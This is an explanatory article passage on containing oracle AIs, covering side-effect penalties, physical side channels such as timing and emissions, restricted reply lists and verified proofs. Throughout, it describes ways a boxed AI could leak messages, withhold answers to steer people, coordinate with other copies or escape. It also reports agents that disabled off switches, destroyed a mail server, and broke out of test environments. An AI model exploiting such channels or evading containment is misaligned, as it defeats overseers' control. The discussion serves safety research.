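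*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises a harder problem. An agent that predicts better foresees more consequences of everything it does, so its penalties rise. Either the agent stops acting, or its designers lower the penalty until it no longer prevents real harm. Making the agent worse at prediction doesn't solve this, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them. How soon this happens is uncertain. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter argued that even a perfect reasoner would find it exponentially difficult to predict a hurricane from a sneeze.

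### Counting only deliberate effects

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom contrast a stray electron that leaves the box with a stream of electrons that the AI aims at something outside. Designers would like to permit the first and forbid the second. The two differ in why the electrons left the box, but no measurement of a single electron can reveal this, because a stray electron and an aimed one have the same mass and charge and may have the same speed and direction.

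Engineers could check whether the pattern in a whole stream of electrons matches data inside the oracle, but ordinary circuits also leak such patterns by accident. To separate deliberate signals from leaks, a rule would need a test such as "Would the oracle have emitted these electrons if they had no effect outside?" Answering this requires knowing the oracle's reasons, and one of the main attractions of a physical rule was that engineers wouldn't need to know them.

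A rule that banned only deliberate effects would also permit careless ones. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an AI agent, trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner, destroyed its own mail server when it could have asked that person to change a password. It failed to realise that its owner would also be unable to use the server. *Agents of Chaos* compares this to the *frame problem*, a classic difficulty in AI research, which is that a system reasoning about an action must represent what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. The owner's loss of email was a serious side effect that the agent hadn't intended.

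### Comparing the world with a baseline

Since 2018, researchers have tested a more general approach on learning agents. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for how far the world is from some *baseline* state. Designers must choose the baseline and how to measure the distance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared several choices in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

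| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt, so a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It saves a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | It ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |

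The stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems in the experiments. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate its weakness with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee itself. This is less of a problem for an oracle that only answers questions, since a blank screen is usually harmless. Arbital describes another case that does affect oracles. If two AIs are each ready to take over when the other stops, each can conclude that its own work makes almost no difference, even if together they change a great deal.

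For the distance, a designer might ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. That measure gives the maximum penalty of 1 for breaking one vase and also for breaking a hundred, because neither is reversible. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, the average loss of access to all possible states:

d = (1/n) · Σ max( r(b, s) − r(a, s), 0 ).

Here n is the number of states, the sum runs over every state s, and r(b, s) and r(a, s) measure how easily the agent can reach s from the baseline state b and from the actual state a. Three vases, each intact or broken, have eight possible states. If we ignore how long it takes to reach them, an agent that starts with three intact vases can reach all eight. Breaking one vase leaves only four states reachable, for a penalty of 4/8, and breaking all three leaves only one, for a penalty of 7/8.

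*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a set of extra goals instead of states. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for any change in how well the agent could achieve those goals. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to achieve them. Five randomly generated goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. This penalty can also be set too high. Reaching the target square earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which left the agent unable to achieve the extra goals, so it received 1 − λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the target. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off switch, because the effect of doing so came later.

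The result with random goals is the best evidence that a side-effect rule can work without a concept of importance. But the designers built the boards from crates, people, vases and switches, so even a random goal involved things that people care about. If the states were arrangements of electrons, a random goal would almost always be about electrons, and preserving it would not protect anyone in particular.

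Later work mostly brings human judgement back in. Lindner and colleagues argue that the existing measures still need a notion of value to tell a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by what people care about, and note that computing relative reachability exactly is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that attainable utility preservation requires value functions that are hard to compute, gives no principled way to set λ and guarantees no particular level of safety. They replace the value functions with scores from evaluators, which can be smaller language models. Naiff and Goel show that an agent penalised for increasing its own abilities, as in attainable utility preservation, can avoid the penalty by building a second agent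 whose abilities the measure doesn't cover. This doesn't avoid a penalty for losing abilities, which is the only kind that relative reachability imposes.

### Which box, and whose physics?

All these rules depend on the oracle being able to identify the screen and the box. Engineers who build a barrier can point at them, but an AI that has the rule as a goal needs a description, and a description of "this lead box" is surprisingly hard to write.

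Coordinates fixed relative to the sun fail within a second, because the Earth moves about 30 kilometres in that time. Coordinates measured from a corner of the building work until someone moves the box. "The space enclosed by lead" moves with the box, but it also describes any larger space the oracle manages to enclose in lead. "These particular pieces of lead" no longer describes the box once a technician replaces a panel. People can still identify the box after such changes because they know what it is for, but a purpose is not a physical quantity. Armstrong and Levinstein have a similar worry about the part of the AI that estimates probabilities. If the penalty refers to it as "that box over there", someone or something can physically modify the box.

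Even a perfect description is written in terms of some theory of physics, which the AI may later reject. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything. *Ontology identification* discusses the same problem for a machine that is meant to produce diamonds but uses models of atoms from around 1900.

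An output rule could fail in two opposite ways when the AI changes its model of physics. As Arbital points out, a penalty that adds up the movements of atoms would drop to zero once the AI decided that only quarks exist. The rule would then forbid nothing. A different measure might jump to its maximum, because every action leads to a completely different state in the new physics.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching states of the new model with states of the old one. The match should let either model simulate the other, with both predicting the same observations. In his test, an agent believes a corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right end, then discovers there are five positions. The program matched the new right end with the old one and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. This is what most people would want, but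 de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models.

Designers could instead write the rule in terms of the AI's own signals, such as "send only brightness values to the screen port". These signals stay the same whatever physics the AI believes in. De Blanc considers a similar approach for goals, in which an agent cares only about its inputs, but finds it unsatisfactory because the builders care about the outside world and the agent may learn to manipulate those inputs. A rule about an oracle's screen port would still apply if the AI's beliefs about physics changed, but it would no longer cover heat, vibration or the rest of the room.

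Lead absorbs radiation whatever the oracle believes about atoms, so a barrier doesn't depend on the AI's theories. But engineers can only shield a room against physical effects they know about, and Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence might make its own discoveries and divide the universe into parts that people didn't know existed.

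## Timing, emissions and other unintended physical outputs

Sealing a box is difficult even against physical effects that engineers understand well. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The confinement problem is how to give the program the data it needs without letting it pass the data on to the program's owner.

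A program that can't write files or send messages can still leak data. If the program's owner gets a copy of the bill for the service, the program can encode data in the bill. Restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program can also vary how much computing it does, and another program on the same machine can detect the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Lampson observed that a suitable code would get the information through reliably however small this effect was, provided it was not zero.

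He called the bill a legitimate channel and the load on the machine a covert channel, because nobody intended the load to carry information. Engineers now use the term *side channel* for any unintended physical route by which a computation gives out or takes in information, and usually keep *covert channel* for a route that a program uses on purpose. If the oracle takes longer over difficult questions, its response time is a side channel, because anyone who times it can guess that the question about the bridge was hard to decide. The same delay is a covert channel if the oracle waits in order to signal to somebody.

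In the bridge example, the designers are in the position of Lampson's customer, and the oracle is the program they don't trust. The designers have an advantage over the customer because Lampson's program has an owner outside who can decode its signals, while an oracle may have nobody. A coded pattern in the oracle's radio emissions is just noise to a person who doesn't know there is a code. The designers lose this advantage if the oracle has an accomplice, such as another copy of the same AI.

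### The main kinds of side channel

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, has surveyed the physical routes out of a data centre. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) uses a standard result of information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, to limit what each one can carry:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N).

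C is the highest possible rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. With B = 10,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, C is 10,000 bits per second. If shielding cuts the signal to a hundredth of the noise, C falls to about 144. C reaches zero only if the signal power is zero, which agrees with Lampson's remark about small effects.

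| Kind | What varies | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When an output appears | How finely an observer can tell times apart |
| Electromagnetic | Radio waves from circuits and cables | Metal blocks most frequencies, and those that get through are too low to carry much |
| Acoustic | Hum and vibration from components | Sound passes poorly from air into metal, but travels well through solids and water |
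| Power | The current a machine draws | Filters remove high frequencies more easily than low ones |
| Heat | Temperature | It changes slowly, so it carries few bits |

Displaying the permitted output also produces physical emissions. Course slides from MIT list "hearing" a screen as an example of a side channel, because the electronics that drive the display make sound. A listener doesn't always need special equipment. Schneier on Security's *Side Channels Are Common* (2024) quotes research showing that the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from computation, and that the leakage can survive compression in an internet call.

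### How much the time of an answer can carry

A timing channel, as Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, transmits information by when something happens rather than by what happens. Suppose the oracle may display its one-bit answer in any of the 60 seconds after the engineer's question, and an observer can tell the seconds apart. The choice of second can carry up to

log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits.

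The timing of each answer on the display can carry 5.9 bits, and the choice between YES and NO adds one more, for a total of 6.9 bits. Over ten questions, the timing alone could carry 59 bits, enough to spell a seven-letter word at 8 bits per letter.

The rule "change only the pixels of this screen" doesn't restrict timing, because the pixels may change at any moment. Read strictly, it forbids radio waves and sound, but no computer can obey it that strictly, and once designers allow a tolerance, any signal below it is permitted. The rule "give an answer to the question" restricts neither timing nor emissions. YES is the same answer after 7 seconds as after 41, and it is still an answer if the power supply hums while the screen shows it. Combining the rules still doesn't restrict timing, since a YES at any second is both a change of pixels and an answer.

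Designers can close the timing gap by specifying in the rule when the output appears. Lampson's general remedy, masking, is to let the caller decide everything that goes into a channel. A simple circuit could hold the oracle's answer and display it exactly 60 seconds after the question. The display time would then carry no information, as long as the answer was always ready. If the oracle could miss the deadline, a blank screen would be a third possible output, and the channel would carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits instead of 1. Lampson warned that enforcing such specifications could take substantial resources and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative. For example, a circuit that released answers only on the quarter-minute would leave four possible display times, so timing could carry 2 bits, but the engineer would usually get her answer sooner.

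Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he considered giving each program a virtual time that depended only on its own activity, so that it couldn't detect what other programs were doing. He doubted that this would be enough, because users can also tell time from outside the system. Similarly, a person using an oracle can time its answers with a watch, even if the oracle has access only to virtual time.

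### Circuits that used more physics than their designers described

A system can use an unintended physical route without being intelligent or wanting to communicate. Two experiments with evolutionary algorithms showed this in electronic hardware. These algorithms generate designs at random, score them, and make altered copies of the best for the next round.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a chip whose logic cells could be rewired by software. The circuit could use at most 100 cells and had to output 5 volts for one of two tones (1 and 10 kilohertz) and 0 volts for the other. The cells had no clock, and each reacted about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones by itself. The algorithm tested 50 designs per generation on the real chip and scored each by the difference between its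 average output voltages for the two tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which mattered. Only 32 did, and some of these had no wired path to the output. One was connected to nothing that could use its result, yet the circuit worked badly when he held that cell constant. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked reliably across the roughly 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but not when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

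Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. The evolutionary algorithm could connect ten transistors through programmable switches. Layzell had found that evolution didn't get started if he rewarded only oscillation, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other high-scoring circuits used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby PCs instead of oscillating stably. The score was based on only 2 milliseconds of output, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to pass.

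The circuits also depended on their surroundings in less useful ways. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because it had been their path to earth. Others worked until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

In both experiments, people described the target as a voltage or a frequency, and the search used whatever in the hardware raised the score. Developers who score an oracle on its answers face a similar problem, because the score is the same however the hardware produces them. But the analogy with a modern AI is limited. Thompson explains that engineers normally restrict how components can interact so that they can ignore such effects, and he had removed those restrictions. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have evolved their radio, since its programmers would have had to specify in advance what could affect the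 circuit. Training a neural network on ordinary digital chips is closer to the simulation, because training adjusts numbers and the chips' designers have worked hard to keep radio noise from changing them.

### Leaks outward and leaks inward

*Side-channels* (2022), a post by the AI safety researcher davidad, argues that if a computer's chips carry out its program perfectly, information can leak out of the computer but not in. Someone outside can use any physical effect of the computer to learn what it is doing, and physical events tend to spread information in all directions. Distance is the best defence, but anyone who receives the output can still observe its timing. A program inside the computer, by contrast, has no thermometer or microphone and can learn about the outside only from the inputs it receives.

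Write x for those inputs and e for everything else about the surroundings, such as the temperature of the room or the country it is in. A deterministic program computes some function f, and if the machine makes no mistakes, then

result = f(x) for every possible e.

To keep the computation from depending on e, davidad would deny the program a clock, network access and random numbers, and use error-correcting memory. The result and every intermediate step would then be the same in a warm room as in a cold one.

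An oracle under these conditions could still affect the outside world through timing, because the number of steps it takes determines how long the engineer waits, even if the oracle has no clock. But it would get no physical feedback on whether anyone had noticed, and could find out only from a later question.

The argument doesn't cover information that the designers give the system deliberately. One of davidad's examples is a program that learns Go by playing against itself, whose inputs would be much the same in a universe with different people and physics. But the bridge oracle has to read English and know about lorries, so it has probably learned from human writing. Blocking its side channels would keep it from discovering the temperature of its room, but it could still know a great deal about engineers.

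### Objections from arithmetic, concurrency and faults

Commenters on davidad's post objected that the results of arithmetic can reveal details of the computer that produced them. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. A chip with eight cores may split a long sum into eight parts, which leaves traces in the rounding errors. In reply, davidad argued that binary arithmetic of this kind is so natural that alien computers would probably use it too. A commenter answered that each small design decision still reveals a few bits of information, and that these bits add up.

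Later work has confirmed that hardware leaves traces in a model's outputs. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, distinguished between types of graphics chip from a model's inputs and outputs, with 83.9% to 100% accuracy when they had access to the model's internals. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, treats rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software. But Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the calculations of several Nvidia chips bit for bit on an ordinary processor. A model therefore couldn't determine from a chip's rounding errors whether it was running on that chip or on an imitation. This supports davidad, since the rounding is part of the function f and not information from the model's surroundings.

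Server load is a more serious exception. Companies usually process several users' requests in one batch, and Thinking Machines found that the batch size changes the order of addition and therefore each user's result. The computation therefore depends on how busy the server is, although nobody gave the model that information. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early in a response can lead a model into a different chain of reasoning. Engineers can remove the leak by always adding in the same order. Cankaya reports that this slowed an early version by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its 2026 model. An oracle that receives one question at a time avoids the problem because its batch size is always one.

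Concurrency raises a related worry because parallel parts of a computation may combine their results in whatever order they finish, and that order depends on heat, memory delays and other physical conditions. One commenter thought massive parallelism would probably make determinism impossible. davidad replied that developers can fix the order with little overhead, and that programs on blockchains already have to run identically on every machine. The evidence now supports davidad for models that are answering questions. Cankaya ran unmodified software and got bit-identical results whenever the batch size, chip model, software and division of work stayed the same, except where a few routines added results in order of arrival. Training software uses such routines more often, so the guarantee is weaker during training.

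Finally, real machines make errors because cosmic rays flip bits in memory and processors have bugs. The post's author responded by citing failure rates of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so the expected number of faults in the whole run is between 0.0002 and 0.06. Any bits that got in this way would be almost perfectly random, so they would reveal nothing useful about life on Earth.

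These failure rates cover only faults that occur by chance. Another commenter was more concerned about faults that a program could provoke, because the time they took to appear might serve as a crude clock and make other known attacks possible. The author conceded that engineering is never perfect, but was confident that a careful laboratory could keep an AI built for one task from learning any virology this way. Whether that confidence is justified for a much more capable system depends on how many unknown bugs its processor has, and the history of processor security is not encouraging.

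### Is physical isolation easy?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider it "reasonably easy" to isolate an oracle physically. MIRI's survey gives this view some support, but only if isolation means limiting covert communication to a few thousand bits per second rather than stopping it. MIRI estimates that the enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors needed for this would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects anyone relying on the design to first build a prototype and try to defeat it.

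MIRI chose its limit to prevent secret training runs and the theft of models. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years. The same limit is extremely loose for an oracle that is supposed to give one-bit answers. In the minute the engineer waits for YES, 300,000 bits could leave the room, enough for about 6,000 words of English.

MIRI's opponent is a government that owns the data centre and may have hidden transmitters in the servers. That gives it an advantage over an oracle, whose designers control the building and can choose the hardware. But MIRI assumes the government is afraid of getting caught even once. An oracle might not be, especially if it needed to send only one message.

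The two views are compatible if "easy" means reducing leaks to a level that engineers can state and measure. Reducing them to zero is harder, partly because nobody can be sure of having found every route. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. MIRI says the physical channels are few enough to cover comprehensively, but calls this a strong claim and asks readers to look for omissions.

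Isolation can also fail through an ordinary configuration error, without any exotic emission. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account in July, had described the cases then known as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had also discounted evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. OpenAI's models had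 escaped a test environment in July by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests had known about the connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal it.

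## Permitting symbols: fixed lists of replies and checked proofs

Even if the designers seal the box as well as they can, the screen can still show almost 50 million bits per frame, far more than the engineer needs to learn about her bridge. The designers can reduce that number by limiting which symbols may appear.

A symbolic rule permits the oracle to output one item from a fixed list L, regardless of the item's meaning or the medium that carries it. For the bridge, L might contain YES, NO and UNKNOWN. The oracle sends a number from 1 to 3 to a simple circuit, which displays a stored picture of the matching word, or of UNKNOWN if it receives any other signal. The oracle can't choose the font, the position of the letters or the colour of a stray pixel, so it can't hide a message in them. As with a pixel rule, a technician can check an output without understanding it.

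A reply chosen from a list of |L| items carries at most log₂ |L| bits, so a reply chosen from three carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Over n questions the oracle can produce |L|ⁿ different sequences of replies. With three permitted replies and twenty questions, that is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Designers can calculate these figures before they switch the oracle on, without assuming anything about its intelligence. The figures cover only the choice of reply, not information carried by timing or radio emissions.

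### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design built around a fixed list of replies, called the low-bandwidth oracle. In the paper's deliberately pessimistic model, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping earns it more reward than anything else, and at least one possible output, e, would eventually lead to its release. The oracle will choose e if it is available, so the designers have to keep e off the list.

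They may not recognise e, because a message that outwits people can look harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using length instead. Designers estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could cause an escape, and permit only shorter ones. If K is 6 bits, L can contain the 32 messages that are 5 bits long. Such a short limit would plausibly rule out elaborate tricks, since 5 bits is less than one letter of ordinary computer text, but Armstrong and O'Rourke give no procedure for estimating K. The limit also addresses only escape, so it doesn't prevent a false YES about a weak bridge.

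To get useful replies, the designers need a reward, which also determines what the symbols mean. In one example, L is a list of companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If r(o) is the final rank of the company o that it named, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

With five companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. If the designers reversed the ranking, the oracle would use the same five names to answer which company performs worst.

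This reward depends on what happens after people read the reply, so the oracle might earn it by making its own prediction come true. If investors buy whatever it names, naming an unlikely winner can make it a likely one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, gets its reward only when nobody reads the answer. They recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The bridge question qualifies, since the reply doesn't change the bridge's strength. But it is hard to score, because nobody sends the lorry after a NO, so the engineer never finds out whether that answer was right. Armstrong and O'Rourke meet a similar difficulty when an oracle recommends a research project. They suggest funding its choice alongside a random project and rewarding the oracle for the difference.

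### Safe replies that are dangerous in combination

The reward must also cover one answer at a time, so that the oracle maximizes only the score for its next reply. An oracle that maximizes its total score over many questions could give a series of replies that are individually harmless but together lead to its escape.

Two oracles can together send a message longer than their designers trust. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which nobody has judged to be safe. If people can check the answer only once they have both halves, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and benefit from the escape. This problem disappears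 if people can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. The design therefore suits questions that people can break into parts and check one at a time.

Enough yes-or-no replies can carry any content, because any plan or program can be written as a string of bits. An operator could ask, "Consider a program that would make me rich. Is its first bit 1?" and then ask about each remaining bit. A program of 1,000 bytes takes 8,000 questions, or about 22 hours at ten seconds each.

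A careful team would never do this, but an oracle can also steer events through ordinary questions. Suppose a laboratory lets the oracle choose between two research projects on twenty occasions. The replies select one of 2²⁰ (about a million) possible histories for the laboratory. Where nobody can check which project was better, the oracle can pick the one that leads to the history that suits it.

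An oracle that scores points for many correct replies would have a reason to steer people, not just the ability, because it would benefit if they gave it more computing power or easier questions. To prevent long-term manipulation, Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list a proposal to reset the oracle after every question, which is separate from the proposal to limit its replies to yes or no. Designers could also write all their questions in advance so that no reply affects the next question, but then they couldn't follow up on what they learn.

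### From a sealed chamber to one verified bit

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky and others, takes the restriction of outputs to its limit. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that the AI might develop other goals, and that the goal of only answering questions is hard to formalize.

Alice stops relying on the goal and puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, so that it can't learn how to control those waves. Bob says the AI can still manipulate the human who reads the answers. When Alice proposes not telling it about humans, Bob replies that it may deduce a great deal from its own code. She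 limits the answers to a few bits. Bob raises the problem of timing, so she fixes when the answers appear.

Bob then asks how a few bits would be useful. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. The answer fits in one bit, but nobody can check it. Bob thinks an AI with bad goals could coordinate with future AIs, even without contact, and choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI.

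Alice's final proposal doesn't require anyone to trust the AI. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof of it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier program checks each step and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. The verifier is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work but says that it is now useless.

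A sound verifier improves on a short list of replies because the oracle can't make it output 1 unless the theorem follows from the axioms, whereas an oracle limited to YES and NO can display either one regardless of the truth. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that the check conclusively accepts a proof and rejects anything else, even if the AI found its candidate by a statistical method.

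The proof itself has to stay in the box. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) warns that a proof can be valid and still contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. If the verifier would accept any of N different proofs, the AI can send log₂ N bits just by choosing among them.

### What an oracle can do by withholding a proof

When the verifier outputs a 0, this shows only that it received no valid proof. If the theorem is provable, the oracle can produce either a 1 or a 0, so it controls one bit. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a post about using boxed AI to solve mathematical problems, calls this "a potentially fatal obstacle". The AI could withhold proofs so that people ask different questions and gradually adopt a plan that suits it.

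Withholding also undermines Christiano's scheme for getting an entire proof out of a one-bit box. People ask a series of AIs whether there is a proof of length 1, of length 2, and so on. After the first success, they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then work through the remaining bits in the same way. This should produce the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short, so no AI chooses which proof people get. The scheme takes about two questions per bit, or about 2,000 for a proof of 1,000 bits.

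The scheme relies on each AI providing a proof whenever it can, because people destroy any AI that fails to provide one. Commenters objected that the AIs might cooperate without communicating. Each could withhold the short, innocent proofs, so that the questions converge on a longer proof that contains a message. Christiano first replied that an AI that cared most about its own punishment wouldn't sacrifice itself for the others, but he later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". So verified replies can also be dangerous in combination.

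*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes making the AI prove its negative answers as well. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the AI questions that depend on secret random numbers, and a false claim is very unlikely to pass. This method can confirm that no proof of a given length begins with a certain string, so a false NO would fail the check. The AI can still refuse to cooperate, but people would see that it had not answered and could try another AI. They might not know whether it was unwilling or unable, since it is hard to judge the difficulty of an unsolved problem.

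In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) limits the oracle's choice by selecting the permitted list at random. Suppose 10¹⁸ outputs would solve a problem and a million of those are dangerous. If the designers permit each output with probability 10⁻¹², about a million solutions remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. A mathematical function can define the list, so nobody has to write it out or recognise any dangerous outputs.

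The method requires dangerous solutions to be rare. Fischer argues that they are, because a plan to take over the world is extremely hard to find. This argument is less convincing if ordinary solutions to the problem also tend to be harmful. If the oracle finds nothing on the list, people may be tempted to permit more outputs. Fischer warns that the oracle could withhold its answer until they permit a dangerous one.

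### Is a one-bit theorem prover useless?

Bob's verdict depends on a demanding standard of usefulness, since he wants to know how the system would save the world. He says that researchers working on that problem seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and that most of their work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice suggests letting the AI propose some, he replies that this would give it a rich output channel again.

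Alice's example of a question for the box was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

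At first, people learned little more from this proof than they would have from Alice's box. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. But knowing that the hypothesis is true is still valuable, because thousands of published results that assume it no longer depend on an unproved conjecture.

Other evidence from 2026 counts against "useless" as a general description. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 years of work. Anthropic's AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Some mathematicians were less impressed than others. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the same theorem,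 said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* suggests that a box of this kind could also help people design software and hardware, find software vulnerabilities and break codes. Some of these uses are dangerous even if every output is correct. For example, someone could use a verified exploit to break into a bank's computers.

Bob's argument is stronger when judged by his own standard. Alpöge could submit the Riemann hypothesis to a checker because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had vetted. By contrast, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. A better theorem prover does not remove the main obstacle to using such a box for AI alignment, which *Pivotal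 acts using an unaligned AGI* identifies as the lack of a mathematical definition of the questions.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence about whether Alice's box would be safe, because Alpöge published all 17 million lines and the box would have destroyed them. But the people who checked the proof took a similar precaution by running the final checkers on an inert copy, which malicious code in the original files could not reach.

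### What a checked proof guarantees

A verified bit depends first on the verifier. In July 2026, Lean's developers (2026) fixed a bug that allowed a malicious program to make the kernel, the core of the checker, accept a proof of any statement. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, that Lean had accepted. A hostile oracle would look for this kind of bug. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent checkers, two of which have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

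A sound verifier can still check the wrong statement. *ProofStudio* (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures what people intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. If Alice had given this version to her box, the verifier would have output 0, and she might have concluded that Fermat's theorem was too hard for the AI. Xena also found that, of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

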